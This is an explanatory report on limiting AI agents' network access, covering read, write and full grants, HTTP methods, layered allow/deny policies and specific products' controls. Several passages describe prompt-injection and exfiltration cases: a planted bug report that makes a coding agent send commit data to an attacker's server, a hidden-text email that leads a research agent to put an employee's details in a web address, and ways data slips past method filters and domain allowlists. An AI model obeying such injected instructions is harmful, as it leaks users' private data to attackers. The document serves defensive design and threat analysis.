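# Limited network access for AI agents: read, write and full grants, and web actions that cannot be undone

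## What it means to give an AI agent network access

An AI agent is a language model that works towards a goal in several steps by calling tools, which are pieces of software that search, run code, read files or send messages. Network access lets some of those tools reach other people's computers over the internet, so the agent can look up a train time, download a software library, post a comment or pay for something from its user's account. Without network access, the agent can work only with what its user has given it.

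Whoever sets up an agent decides how much network access to allow. A grant is a permission that specifies what the agent may do, where, with whose credentials and for how long. Its scope is the set of operations, destinations and data it covers. Grants range roughly from read access (searching and retrieving) through write access (changing something at named services) to full access (any request to any destination). The choice matters more on the web than in a private document because some web actions cannot be undone.

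### From a tool call to the network

A language model produces text and has no network connection of its own. When a task needs a web page, the model writes a tool call, which is structured text that names a tool and fills in its arguments. OpenAI's *Function calling*, a developer guide, divided the exchange into five steps as of September 2026. The application sends the model a prompt and a list of available tools. The model answers with a tool call. The application runs its own code with the call's arguments, then sends the output back to the model along with the exchange so far. The model then writes an answer or another tool call, which the application handles in the same way.

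The guide's main example is a weather tool that takes a location. The model fills in "Paris", and the application's code finds the temperature and sends a short text giving 25 degrees back to the model. A tool that emails Bob or refunds a lost order works the same way, except that the application runs different code.

A model proposes tool calls and another program executes them, so limits on an agent belong between those two steps. Aalto University's *Tools, Agents, and Workflow Automation* tells students that the application inspects and validates a tool call before executing it. The model can write a call to any address, but nothing happens until the program acts on it. What a network grant allows therefore depends on which tools that program offers, which arguments it accepts, and whose password it attaches. A line in the prompt asking the model to stay off certain sites will change what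 the model tends to propose, but it won't stop the program from carrying out a bad proposal.

### The parts of a web request

An agent does most things on the web by sending messages in HTTP, the protocol that browsers and servers use. *HTTP/1.1*, by Fielding, Nottingham and Reschke, specifies that a request consists of a request line, header fields, an empty line and an optional body, in that order. A request to book a hotel room might look like this.

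```
POST /bookings?currency=EUR HTTP/1.1
Host: www.hotel.example
Content-Type: application/x-www-form-urlencoded
Content-Length: 56
Cookie: session=8f3a2c

room=double&arrive=2026-11-09&leave=2026-11-11&guest=Kim
```

| Part | In the example | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Method | `POST` | The kind of operation |
| Host | `www.hotel.example` | The site that should receive the request |
| Path | `/bookings` | The page or service on that site |
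| Query | `currency=EUR` | Extra values inside the address |
| Headers | `Content-Type` and the lines around it | Information about the request |
| Cookie | `session=8f3a2c` | A link to an earlier visit or login |
| Body | `room=double` and what follows | The submitted data |

MDN's *HTTP request methods*, a reference for web developers, describes GET as a request for a representation of a resource and POST as a submission that often changes something on the server. A GET request "should only retrieve data", but the protocol can't force the people who build websites to follow that rule.

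The IETF, which publishes internet standards, divides a full web address into a scheme (such as https), an authority (the host and sometimes a port number), a path, a query and a fragment. The scheme, host and port together form the origin, which browsers use to tell one site from another. The client sends the server the path and query but not the fragment, which is the part after a hash sign.

Cookies determine which user a server associates with a request. HTTP is mostly stateless, which means a server handles each request independently of earlier ones. *HTTP State Management Mechanism* (Barth, 2011) defines the two headers that work around this. The server sends a value in a Set-Cookie header, and the client returns it in a Cookie header with later requests. *HTTP Cookies* explains that the value can be anything useful to the server, such as a user identifier or a database key. After a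 user logs in, the value commonly identifies that login. The hotel's server therefore treats the request above as coming from the person who signed in, regardless of who or what composed it.

Data can leave in any of these parts, including the address, because websites routinely log the addresses that visitors request. OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) gives the example of an address on an attacker's server that ends in `collect?data=` followed by a private detail. Loading the address delivers the detail to the attacker, and the user may see nothing if the request happens in the background, for example to display an image. An address can also hold a long passage of text, since Fielding and colleagues recommend that all software support request lines of at least 8,000 bytes, enough for more than a thousand words of English.

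### The channels, one by one

Search sends out less information than other kinds of network access. The tool passes a query to one search service and returns a list of titles, addresses and usually short excerpts. The listed sites receive nothing until something opens them. The search service does receive the query, and a query about a rare illness or an unannounced merger is revealing by itself.

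A page-fetching tool sends an address and brings back the text found there. Anthropic's *Web fetch tool* documents a tool version dated February 2026, in which Anthropic's interface retrieves the page, so the developer's application makes no request to the site. The tool extracts text from PDFs but cannot handle pages that a script builds in the browser. Models commonly search first and then fetch the most promising results. The text that comes back is much longer than the address sent. Anthropic puts an average web page at about 2,500 tokens (the word fragments in which models process text) and a research paper at about 125,000. Nearly all of this text was written by someone other than the user. The address, though short, usually carries some information to the site. OpenAI's *ChatGPT generated links* describes a link to a car-search service that helps the user find a car and also tells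 the service that the user lives in London.

An agent that can run a script or a shell command has much broader network access, because it can compose raw HTTP requests with any method, headers and body unless something outside the script prevents it. It can receive web pages, data files, and software packages that it may then install and run. OpenAI's *Agent internet access*, an undated documentation page for cloud tasks in the coding agent Codex, lists prompt injection, theft of code or secrets, and malware among the risks. Codex therefore turns internet access off by default while the agent works, although the setup scripts that run beforehand have full access.

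An agent with a browser works on pages made for people. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes an agent mode that views pages, clicks and types inside the user's own browser, with the same context and data as the user. The browser sends whatever it would send for a human at the keyboard, including the cookies of sites where the user is logged in and any requests that a page's scripts make automatically. The agent receives the page as displayed, which may be the user's bank statement. A single click can do something trivial or place an order, and the tool call looks much the same either way.

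Messaging tools send text to a recipient and get back little beyond a confirmation. Most can also read the mailbox or chat, which brings in anything that anyone has chosen to write to the user. An agent with a messaging tool but no web tool can still trigger a web request by posting a link, because chat systems such as Slack and Discord fetch any pasted link to show a title and preview image. The software developer Simon Willison (2024) drew attention to this behavior, which is called "unfurling".

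Connected accounts are accounts on services such as a calendar, a code repository or a shop, where the user has already signed in and given the software a credential. The tool attaches that credential to each call, so the service treats the call as the user's own. The service returns private records, often mixed with text written by strangers. For example, a mailbox can contain both payslips and spam.

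### Prompt injection and exfiltration

All of these channels return their results into the same stream of text that holds the user's instructions, which makes prompt injection possible. Prompt injection is text in a page, message or file that an agent reads as data but obeys as an instruction. Willison named it after SQL injection, an older attack in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command. *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) argues that prompt injection works because models cannot reliably rank instructions by where they came from. An agent that reads a web page telling it to look up the user's private data and email it to an outsider may therefore do so.

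Exfiltration means sending private data to someone who should not have it. OpenAI uses a coding task to show how text an agent reads can lead to exfiltration. A user asks Codex to fix an issue in a public bug tracker. In the issue, an attacker has written instructions to run a short command and report the output. The command sends the latest entry in the project's change history to an outside server. The attacker only has to write the bug report and does not need to break into any system.

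Such theft requires all three of the capabilities that Willison calls the lethal trifecta: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate externally. An agent that reads hostile pages but cannot send anything out may give its user a bad answer, but it cannot leak private data. An agent that can send data but reads only trusted text never receives the attacker's instructions, and one without access to private data has none to leak.

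The trifecta is a test for data theft, which makes it too narrow for an agent with write access. An injected instruction to delete messages or order the wrong goods can do harm without access to private data. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) uses a broader pair of terms from software security. An attacker needs a source, which is a way to influence the system, and a sink, which is a capability that becomes dangerous in the wrong context. Sending data to a third party, following a link or using a tool can each be a sink.

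OpenAI reproduces an email, reported by outside researchers in 2025, that reads like routine correspondence about a company restructuring. It asks the recipient's AI assistant to extract an employee's name and address and submit them to a "compliance validation system". In testing, the attack succeeded half the time when the user had asked ChatGPT to research the day's emails. That result covers only one attack and one prompt that favoured it, so it doesn't show how often such attacks succeed in general. OpenAI adds that newer models resist crude commands better and that most attacks it knows of fail because the model refuses, but it gives no count.

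Willison lists seventeen products and features, including Microsoft 365 Copilot, Slack and Google Bard, that researchers had shown by June 2025 to be vulnerable to this kind of data theft. Vendors fixed almost all of them promptly, usually by closing the route by which data left rather than by teaching the model to recognise every hostile text. In 2026, OpenAI similarly advised designing systems so that a successful manipulation can do only limited damage. A vendor and one of its more persistent critics agree on this, which is a good reason to put more weight on what an agent can do than on how well it resists persuasion.

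### Least privilege

The principle of least privilege, a computer security rule for limiting access, is much older than language models. In 1974 Jerome Saltzer, writing about the security of Multics, an early multi-user computer system, held that every program and privileged user should operate with "the least amount of privilege necessary to complete the job" (quoted in lecture slides by Kent Seamons). According to *Security Design Principles* (2012), he and Michael Schroeder expanded the article into a tutorial the following year. That tutorial, *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), is the usual source for the principle.

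"The Protection of Information in Computer Systems", by Saltzer and Schroeder, has a glossary whose terms still apply to AI agents. A permission is a particular form of allowed access, such as permission to read as opposed to permission to write. A principal is the entity that receives authorizations, and so the unit of accountability. The glossary's term for the exfiltration problem is "confinement", which means letting a borrowed program use data while ensuring that the program cannot release it.

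For an ordinary program, an unneeded permission is mostly a risk if the program has a bug. An agent's next step depends on the text it has just read, so a stranger's web page can try to make it use permissions its task doesn't require. Developers can narrow those permissions even by limiting the arguments a tool accepts. OpenAI advises developers not to make the model fill in values that the application already knows. If the code has the order number, for example, the refund tool should not take it as an argument. This advice is meant to reduce the burden on the model, but it also prevents injected text from redirecting the refund to a different order.

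Limiting network access can cause tasks to fail. A coding agent that may contact only three domains will stall when it needs a library hosted on a fourth, and OpenAI concedes that finding the right list can take trial and error. Least privilege, which means granting only the access a job needs, is also hard to apply to a job like "sort out my trip", because nobody can say in advance which sites it will involve.

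### A hotel booking

A user asks an agent to find a hotel in Lisbon for the nights of 9 and 10 November 2026, book a room, and email the dates to a colleague. The agent has a search tool, a browser in which the user is logged in to a booking site, and access to the user's email.

1. Search the web for hotels in Lisbon with rooms on those nights.
2. Open several of the results and read the prices, reviews and cancellation terms.
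3. Choose a hotel and open its page on the booking site.
4. Fill in the guest's name, the dates and the room type.
5. Select the payment card stored in the user's account.
6. Submit the booking.
7. Read the confirmation that arrives in the user's mailbox.
8. Look up the colleague's address in the user's contacts.
9. Write an email with the dates and send it.

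## Where the line between read, write and full access is drawn

The first three steps of the Lisbon booking only retrieve information. The sixth spends the user's money, and the ninth sends a colleague a message. A single permission for the whole task would have to allow the payment, so the agent would be able to spend money even while reading hotel reviews written by strangers. Splitting the permission avoids that, but someone has to decide where read access ends and write access begins. Software makers put the boundary in different places, so the same action can count as reading in one product and writing in another.

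### The six elements of a grant

Written out in full, a grant has six elements:

```
(agent, channel, destinations, operations, credentials, duration)
```

The channel is the route the agent uses, such as search, page fetching or a mail tool. Destinations can be sites, services or recipients. If a grant lists no credentials, the agent's requests carry no login.

A request has one value for each element, and the grant allows the request only if all six match. Suppose Kim gives a booking agent this grant:

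```
(booking agent, browser, {www.hotel.example}, {GET, POST},
 {Kim's login}, until 18:00 on 1 November)
```

At 15:00 on 1 November, the agent uses Kim's login to submit the hotel's form through the browser. The request meets every condition of the grant, so it goes out. The same request fails at 18:05 because the grant has expired. A request at 15:00 with the login of Kim's employer also fails, even though the site and method are allowed, because the grant doesn't cover that login.

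A grant allows every operation on its list at every destination on its list, so a careless grant allows more than it seems to. The booking agent has to read reviews on sites that nobody can name in advance, and it has to send a POST request to the booking site. One grant listing "any site" and "GET, POST" covers both needs, but it also lets the agent post anything anywhere, which is full access. Two grants work better, one for GET at any site without a login and one for GET or POST at the booking site with Kim's login. Each request then has to match one of the two in full, so the agent can't combine the destination from one with the method from the other.

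### Combining several layers

Usually more than one party sets limits. A company may have a policy for all its agents, an employee may have personal settings, and a particular task may come with limits of its own. Each of these layers has an allowed set, which contains every request that matches one of its grants, and possibly a denied set. Under the strict rule, a request goes through only if every layer allows it and no layer denies it:

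```
permitted = (A1 ∩ A2 ∩ A3) − (D1 ∪ D2 ∪ D3)
```

A1 to A3 are the allowed sets, and D1 to D3 are the denied sets. The intersection (∩) contains only requests found in all three allowed sets, and the union (∪) contains requests found in any denied set. Adding a layer can therefore shrink the result but never enlarge it.

Take these three layers for the hotel task, with agent, channel and credentials matching throughout:

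- The company allows GET at any site and POST to `www.hotel.example`, `mail.example` and `forum.example`. It denies all requests to `files.example`.
- The user allows GET at any site and POST to `www.hotel.example` and `mail.example`.
- The task allows GET at any site and POST to `www.hotel.example`, until 18:00 on 1 November.

| Request on 1 November | Company | User | Task | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
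| GET `reviews.example`, 15:00 | allows | allows | allows | goes through |
| POST `www.hotel.example`, 15:00 | allows | allows | allows | goes through |
| POST `www.hotel.example`, 18:05 | allows | allows | no match | refused |
| POST `mail.example`, 15:00 | allows | allows | no match | refused |
| GET `files.example`, 15:00 | denies | allows | allows | refused |

Only one POST destination appears in all three lists, so the agent can book the room but cannot email the colleague. Widening the user's personal settings wouldn't help, because the mail service is missing from the task's limits. Whoever wrote those limits has to add it.

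Real products follow this rule only in part. OpenAI's *Permissions* describes profiles that limit the commands Codex runs on a user's own machine. OpenAI labels the feature a beta and the page is undated, so the details may change. For network domains, a denial overrides an allowance, as in the formula. For files, a more specific rule can reopen part of a denied area. For example, a profile may deny the user's documents folder but allow writing in one folder inside it. Settings files also add to one another instead of narrowing one another. If an organisation's file lists one project folder and the user's file lists another under the same profile name, the profile covers the union of the two, so a user can enlarge it.

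An administrator who wants an intersection has to use a separate requirements file that users cannot override. OpenAI's *Configuration Reference* lists a setting for that file that makes Codex ignore any allowed domains the user adds to the administrator's. This applies even if the administrator allows no domains.

The order of checks can matter as much as the rules themselves. Jin, Jiao and Tong (2026), in *Agentao*, describe a publicly available program that sits between a model and its tools and answers each proposed call with allow, prompt or deny. One of its rules matches only if the tool's name, the arguments and the current state all meet the rule's conditions, which is the same all-or-nothing matching as in the six-part grant. The program then works down a list:

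1. It denies calls that fail a fixed safety check.
2. In read-only mode, it denies any tool without a read-only flag.
3. It applies denials set for this particular run.
4. It looks through the rules of the host (the application that contains the agent) and returns the result of the first match.
5. It does the same with the rules of the current mode.
6. If nothing has matched, it asks for confirmation where the tool requires it and otherwise allows the call.

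If a host rule allows a call, the process ends at step 4, so a denial among the mode's rules never takes effect. The final step also allows a valid tool call by default, whereas the six-part scheme refuses a request that matches no grant. Anyone relying on "any denial wins" should check that the product works that way, ideally by testing two conflicting rules.

### Drawing the line by HTTP method

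No standard defines read, write and full access for AI agents. The closest is *HTTP Semantics* (Fielding, Nottingham and Reschke, 2022, RFC 9110), which classifies web request methods by whether they are safe and whether they are idempotent.

*The HTTP QUERY Method* (Reschke, Snell and Bishop, 2026) restates that a request is safe when the client neither requests nor expects any change to the state of the resource it addresses. This definition covers only what the client asks for, so the server may still do other things, such as log the visit or update its statistics (MDN, *Safe (HTTP Methods)*).

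A method is idempotent if sending the same request several times is meant to have the same effect as sending it once. MDN's *Idempotent* explains that a client can then resend a request without harm if it doesn't know whether the first one arrived. IANA's *Hypertext Transfer Protocol (HTTP) Method Registry* (2014), the official list of methods, records whether each one is safe and whether it is idempotent.

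| Method | Safe | Idempotent | In the hotel task |
|---|---|---|---|
| GET, HEAD, OPTIONS | yes | yes | Read the cancellation terms |
| QUERY | yes | yes | Send a long search |
| PUT, DELETE | no | yes | Replace the guest's details, or delete the booking |
| POST, PATCH | no | not guaranteed | Book the room, or change part of the booking |

An idempotent request can still be harmful. Deleting a booking twice has the same effect as deleting it once, but the user still loses the booking. Idempotence matters mostly for retries. If the connection drops just after the agent submits a booking with POST, which isn't guaranteed to be idempotent, a second attempt may reserve a second room.

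A rule based on HTTP methods is easy to write, and Codex's cloud version offers one. Users who turn on internet access choose which domains the agent may contact, and can also restrict requests to GET, HEAD and OPTIONS. Together, these two settings nearly produce the three levels. With the method restriction, the agent has read access, either at listed domains or everywhere. Without it, a domain list gives write access at those domains, and the "All" setting gives full access. Neither setting covers credentials, so whether an agent with "All" and no method restriction holds a useful login depends on what else the user has put in its environment.

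The preset domain list called "Common dependencies" shows why the method setting matters. It contains 71 domains from which developers commonly download software, including github.com, gitlab.com and google.com. If POST is available, the agent can also submit things to those three sites. In the planted bug report described earlier, the attacker's command sent a POST to httpbin.org. The preset list would block that request because it doesn't include the domain, and the method restriction would block it because it is a POST. Using both leaves some protection if one is too loose.

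Codex handles network access differently on a user's own machine. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* explains that in the default mode, commands can edit files in the project but have no network access. Once the user turns access on, a local proxy can restrict it by domain. In limited mode, the proxy allows GET, HEAD and OPTIONS requests and refuses encrypted requests whose method it cannot inspect. Full mode doesn't restrict methods in this way, but domain rules apply in both modes.

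According to OpenAI, a permission profile with network access turned on has full network behaviour by default. One of the sample profiles, `readonly-net`, lets commands read the project's files and contact `api.openai.com`. "Read-only" here describes the files. The sample doesn't select limited mode, so a command running under it could send a POST to the permitted domain. A user who sees "read-only" in a profile name should check what it applies to before assuming that the agent can't submit anything.

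Even the strictest method setting isn't a guarantee, since addresses can carry private data and some websites misuse GET.

### Drawing the line by site

When a browser agent clicks a button, the page's code usually determines which HTTP request is sent. Google's Chrome therefore sets the agent's access by site rather than by HTTP method. *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025) describes this design, called Agent Origin Sets, which keeps two lists of origins for each session.

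Gemini, Google's model, may read content from read-only origins, and may read, click and type on read-writable ones. If the agent is comparing hotels, a review site could be read-only and the booking site read-writable. An advertiser's frame embedded in either page would be on neither list, so Chrome would not show it to the model. Information from the readable sites could pass only to the writable ones, which limits where a manipulated agent could send it.

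The model can propose a new origin but cannot add one. A separate gating function decides whether the origin is relevant to the task. This function doesn't see web content, so a hostile page cannot influence it directly. When the model writes a page address itself, Chrome also runs a fixed check that the address is known and public, because an invented address could contain private data. Parker describes a similar separation of read and write calls for tools outside the browser.

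For a browser this is a more natural boundary than the HTTP method, since nobody has to know what a button sends. But it treats each origin as a unit. Once the booking site is writable, an agent can fill in a form there, submit it, cancel an existing reservation or post a review. Webmail has the same problem, because the agent reads the hotel's confirmation and sends the colleague's email on the same site. Chrome handles some of this by asking the user to confirm purchases and messages beforehand, which is a different kind of control.

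When Google announced the two lists in December 2025, Parker wrote that the first version tracked only the read-writable set, because Google wanted to see how the restrictions affected real tasks. Chrome therefore had no separate class of sites that its agent could read but not click on. Google does not seem to have announced since then that it added the read-only set, though it may have done so without saying so publicly.

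### Drawing the line by program, host and path

NVIDIA's *What is the best way to enforce least-privilege network access* (2026) describes a finer method. OpenShell, the company's software for running agents in an isolated environment, blocks every outgoing connection unless a policy allows it. As of March 2026, a policy named both the destination and the program allowed to contact it. If a policy lets the version-control program `git` reach a code repository, OpenShell still blocks a script that tries to reach it through another program.

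OpenShell can also check the method and the path of each request, provided its proxy decrypts the traffic. This separates actions that an origin rule lumps together. On the booking site, a policy could contain three rules:

- Allow GET for `/rooms` and the pages under it.
- Allow POST for `/search`.
- Allow POST for `/bookings` only in the policy used for the final step.

Under the first two rules, the agent could find a room but not reserve it. NVIDIA's own example is an interface where an agent may GET records but not POST, PATCH or DELETE them.

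Path rules require someone to know what each path does. A documented programming interface usually makes that possible, but an ordinary shop website may not publish its paths and can change them without notice. If a service sends all its operations to a single path and names the operation in the request body, a path rule can't distinguish between them. Tying access to a program also helps less when the program is general-purpose, such as a Python interpreter that will run any script the agent writes.

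NVIDIA suggests starting with a minimal policy and widening it after reviewing the log of refused connections, which OpenShell can do without a restart. This seems the only practical way to build a list of allowed connections, but it carries a risk because a prompt injection can also cause refused connections. Whoever widens the policy has to check whether the task needed each connection, since the agent's attempt doesn't show that it did. NVIDIA's page is a product description and includes no test of how often people get these policies right.

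### Drawing the line with presets

Few users will write path rules for a hotel booking, and presets spare them the work. NVIDIA's *What's a safe default for running an AI coding agent* (2026) describes the three tiers that NemoClaw, another NVIDIA product for running agents, had as of June 2026.

Balanced, the default, adds five presets to a baseline policy: npm and pypi (collections of JavaScript and Python software), huggingface (a site for sharing AI models), brew (a software installer) and brave (a search service). It leaves messaging and office tools off. Restricted is meant for stricter deployments. Open also permits services such as Slack, Discord, Telegram, Jira and Outlook.

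These tiers sort requests by the kind of service involved, though they resemble read, write and full access. Moving from Balanced to Open mainly gives the agent ways to reach people. That boundary is sensible, because a mistaken message does a kind of harm that a mistaken download doesn't. Even so, naming a service doesn't specify what the agent may do there. People both download and publish software on npm, for example, and a user can't tell from a tier's name whether the agent may do both. Open also falls well short of full access in the sense used so far, because it adds a handful of named services rather than permitting any destination.

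### Drawing the line with tool labels

Agentao puts its boundary at the tool call, before any web request exists. Each tool has a read-only flag, and Jin and colleagues define four modes:

- Read-only mode denies any tool without the flag and allows safe reading and search.
- Workspace-write mode allows controlled edits to project files, asks before broad shell or network actions, and denies destructive commands.
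- Full-access mode allows ordinary tools but keeps the checks on high-risk actions.
- Plan mode allows planning and safe inspection, and denies changes to files, memory and tasks.

In this scheme, "write" refers to project files, so write access does not include unconditional permission to post on a website. Some checks remain even under "full" access, whereas Codex's `:danger-full-access` profile removes all restrictions on local commands.

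Labels work well for tools that do one thing, such as "look up calendar entries" or "delete calendar entry". They don't work for a tool called "click", because one click might open a photograph and another might pay for a room. Agentao's rules can depend on a call's arguments as well as its name, which helps when the argument is a web address but much less when it is a position on the screen.

A label is also only as reliable as the person who attached it. Jin and colleagues advise against trusting metadata from plugins or outside servers, yet read-only mode depends on a flag that is itself metadata. The host should therefore set the flag itself for tools from unfamiliar suppliers. Codex has a similar arrangement for connected apps, where users can block tools that the supplier has marked as destructive or "open world", which roughly means that they deal with outside parties. These settings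 don't block destructive tools that the supplier hasn't labelled.

### The levels across the channels

"Read-only" has at least three meanings across these approaches: files that commands cannot change, tools flagged as read-only, and sites where a browser agent may look but not click. This report defines read, write and full access by their effects on the remote system, and these definitions apply to each channel as follows.

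| Channel | Read access | Write access | Full access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search | Send queries to a search service | Same as read access | Use any search service |
| Page fetching | Retrieve pages, from a list of sites or from the whole web | Same as read access | Retrieve any address |
| HTTP request | Send requests that ask for no change | Send any request the task needs to named services | Send any request to any destination |
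| Message | Open messages already received | Send through named services, preferably to named people | Send to anyone through any service |
| Account | View records in named accounts | Change records in named accounts | Use any account whose login the grant includes |

A grant has to specify the channel because products often set each channel separately. Codex on a user's machine keeps command networking off by default, but its search tool still works. That tool has three settings: "disabled" removes it, "live" fetches current pages, and "cached", the default, uses an index that OpenAI maintains. Cached search also has leaks. Selecting full access for commands changes the search default to "live" as well. A permission profile for commands doesn't govern connected apps, the browser or the cloud version, which each have their own controls. The question "Does the agent have internet access?"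 may therefore have four or five different answers on one machine.

The hotel task divides like this:

| Step | Lowest level that permits it | What the grant must also cover |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Search for hotels | Read | A search service |
| 2. Open several results | Read | Sites that nobody can list in advance |
| 3. Open the hotel's page | Read | The booking site |
| 4. Fill in names and dates | Write | Typing on the booking site |
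| 5. Select the stored card | Write | The user's booking account |
| 6. Submit the booking | Write | The booking request and the payment |
| 7. Read the confirmation | Read | The user's mailbox |
| 8. Look up the colleague | Read | The user's contacts |
| 9. Send the dates | Write | The mail service, with the colleague as recipient |

Step 1 requires read access, and step 4 requires write access. Treating the typing in step 4 as write access is the cautious choice, because a page's scripts may save each entry as the agent types it, and the agent often can't see whether they do. Step 4 could arguably require only read access, since the agent hasn't submitted anything yet.

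No step needs full access. The agent needs to read many sites but write to only two services, and full access would allow a wide range of operations on all of them. People may well grant it anyway because it is one setting, while the narrower arrangement takes about four grants: reading public pages without a login, using the booking site with a login, reading the mailbox and contacts, and sending mail to a single recipient.

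The levels also don't rank actions by risk. Steps 7 and 8 need only read access, but they open the user's mailbox and address book. Posting a comment on a public page without a login needs write access and may expose nothing private. Listing the credentials in a grant shows this difference, which the words "read" and "write" alone don't convey.

### Four hard cases

Reschke and colleagues give the example of a search for ten items from a feed. A website can accept it as a GET request, with the search terms in the address, or as a POST request, with the terms in the body. Developers may choose POST because a long query may exceed an unknown length limit along the way, and because servers log addresses more often than bodies. But an observer who doesn't know the server can't tell the POST version from a request that changes something.

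The search is not meant to change anything, so read access should cover it. Codex's method restriction would still block it because it uses POST. Chrome's design would let the agent type in the search box only if the origin were read-writable. A path rule can permit the search by allowing POST only for the search path.

The QUERY method, which became a proposed internet standard in June 2026, addresses this problem. A QUERY request carries its search terms in the body, as POST does, and the standard classes it as safe. InfoQ (2026), a software news site, reported in September that a widely used library for the Rust programming language had added support and that several other projects were tracking the change, but it expected adoption to take years. Permission systems will also need updating, because a rule that permits only GET, HEAD and OPTIONS will refuse a QUERY request even though QUERY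 is also defined as safe.

An agent that saves the email to the colleague as a draft, without sending it, needs write access. Nobody else sees the draft and the user can delete it, but saving it creates a new record on someone else's server. A tool that saves drafts should therefore not be flagged as read-only just because it sends nothing.

The case also shows that write access is better granted as a list of operations than as a single permission. A grant can include "create draft" and leave out "send". The agent then finishes nearly all of step 9, and the user reads the message and sends it. Such a grant is impossible on services that combine both operations in one permission, however carefully the user words the instruction.

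Suppose an agent opens a review site and a cookie banner covers the page, with buttons to accept or refuse tracking. Clicking a button may store the choice only in the browser, or may also send it to the site, so a rule based on the HTTP method will give different results on different sites. Under Chrome's two-list design, the agent could not dismiss the banner on a read-only origin.

Accepting optional cookies should require write access, because the agent consents to tracking on the user's behalf and other companies may act on that consent. Refusing them also records a choice, but it doesn't commit the user to anything, so a read grant should include "refuse optional cookies" as a named exception. Without that exception, the agent either gets stuck on a large share of ordinary websites or needs permission to click on all of them.

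**Liking a post** requires write access because it publishes the user's approval under the user's name. A second click usually removes the like, but the author may already have received a notification.

A well-built site would use an unsafe HTTP method such as POST to record a like, so a method restriction would block it. An origin rule that lets the agent click anywhere on the site would allow likes, comments and direct messages. If the agent only needs to read a public forum, the easiest protection is to leave the login out of the grant. The agent can still press the like button, but the site has no account to credit with the like.

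## How read-only access can still leak data or change something

A read-only grant that leaves out the user's login keeps an agent from acting in the user's name, but the agent can still leak data or cause unwanted changes. If it writes its own web addresses, it can send out anything it has read by including it in them. Some websites also delete or cancel things when a visitor opens a link.

### Private data in a web address

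A search on the booking site might begin like this:

```
GET /search?city=Lisbon&arrive=2026-11-09&guests=1 HTTP/1.1
Host: www.hotel.example
```

The site's operator receives Kim's destination and arrival date before Kim sees any rooms, and Kim is happy with that. But if the values after the question mark in the URL came from Kim's mailbox, the request would still be a valid GET, and a filter that checks only HTTP methods would let it through.

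A method filter stops the attack in the planted bug report from OpenAI's Codex documentation only because the attacker's command uses POST to send the project's latest commit, a saved set of code changes with a short message. The filter would not block a GET request for a page whose address ends in the commit message. A commit message is usually a line or two long and fits easily in one address. A long piece of code might need several addresses, whereas the body of a POST request, which the filter does block, has room for whole files.

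The Record's *OpenAI fixes zero-click ShadowLeak vulnerability affecting ChatGPT Deep Research agent* describes how the security company Radware demonstrated this attack on a real product in 2025, apparently with the restructuring email described earlier. The instructions were hidden in white text, and the user never had to open the email. When the user asked ChatGPT's Deep Research agent to summarize the day's emails, the agent opened a web address containing the employee's details.

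Radware reported the problem on 18 June, and OpenAI said by early August that it had fixed it. Radware had seen no attackers using the method. It said a business customer would have had almost no way to notice a theft, because the requests came from OpenAI's servers and left no trace on the customer's network.

### Why a list of trusted sites falls short

A domain allowlist would stop both versions of the Codex leak as long as the attacker's server isn't on it. OpenAI calls such lists helpful but incomplete, partly because many legitimate sites use redirects, which send a visitor to another address. If a program checks only the first address, a link that starts on a trusted domain can end at the attacker's server. Checking every address along the way would help.

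Checking redirects doesn't help when a trusted site accepts content from anyone. *What domains should I add to my allowlist?* (2026), by PromptArmor, a company that researches attacks on AI systems, reviews several commonly allowed domains. Anyone with a free account can publish a package on npm or a file on GitHub, so an injected instruction can make an agent publish private data there. Google's document service also hosts forms, and PromptArmor warns that a link to an attacker's form can send data out through a GET request.

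A method filter and a domain list therefore each miss different leaks, and one kind gets past both:

| How the data leaves | GET-only rule | Domain list |
|---|---|---|
| POST to an unlisted server | blocks | blocks |
| GET to an unlisted server, with the data in the address | allows | blocks |
| POST to a listed site where anyone can publish | blocks | allows |
| GET to a listed site that takes in data through its addresses | allows | allows |

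Withholding the user's login doesn't prevent the leak in the third row. Many services accept uploads from anyone with a valid key, and PromptArmor points out that an attacker can supply their own. The agent then uploads the data to the attacker's account without using the user's account.

A wildcard in an allowlist can let in more sites than intended. A company may allow every address under `amazonaws.com` because it stores files there, but any other Amazon customer, including an attacker, can rent an address under the same name. Products also interpret the same entry differently. The version of OpenAI's Codex that runs on a user's machine matches a plain entry only to that exact host and requires a wildcard for anything beneath it. According to an earlier edition of Anthropic's web fetch documentation, an entry covered subdomains automatically, so `example.com` also covered `docs.example.com`.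 Under that rule, allowing `google.com` would also allow Google's forms. The same edition warned about look-alike names, such as an Amazon address with a Cyrillic "а" in place of the Latin letter.

A stricter list of allowed sites isn't always safer in practice. OpenAI argues that strict lists cause so many false alarms that people learn to click through warnings without thinking. That seems plausible for ordinary browsing, where nobody can predict which sites will be useful. It applies less to a coding agent that needs the same five software sites every day.

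### Fetching only addresses that are already public

OpenAI's alternative is to check the exact address instead of the reputation of the site. If an address already existed on the public web before the conversation began, it is unlikely to contain something private from that conversation. As of January 2026, the check worked as follows:

1. A crawler, which is a program that finds web pages by following links, builds an index of public addresses. It has no access to users' conversations or accounts.
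2. When an agent is about to fetch an address automatically, the system looks for that exact address in the index.
3. If the address is there, the agent can load it.
4. If it isn't, the system tells the agent to try another site or warns the user that the link may contain information from the conversation.

An attacker's address with Kim's private details at the end will normally fail this check, because the crawler has had no chance to find it. The check doesn't depend on the model's judgment, so it works even if the attacker has completely deceived the model. This is a considerable advantage over training the model to refuse.

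The rule can interfere with harmless tasks like the hotel booking. A page listing rooms for two particular nights may have an address that no crawler has recorded, even though the address contains nothing secret. The agent then has to find another page or interrupt the user. OpenAI's rule probably causes fewer warnings than a short list of approved sites would, but it can't eliminate them.

In March 2026, OpenAI described this protection, which it called Safe Url. It is meant to detect when the assistant is about to send a third party something it learned in a conversation. ChatGPT then either shows the user the information and asks for confirmation, or blocks the request and tells the agent to find another way. OpenAI also applied Safe Url to navigation and bookmarks in its Atlas browser, and to searches and navigation in Deep Research. Including searches is sensible because queries can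 also reveal information.

With its Safe Url check, OpenAI guarantees only that the agent won't quietly leak user-specific data through the web address itself. A page that passes the check may still contain false information or hostile instructions.

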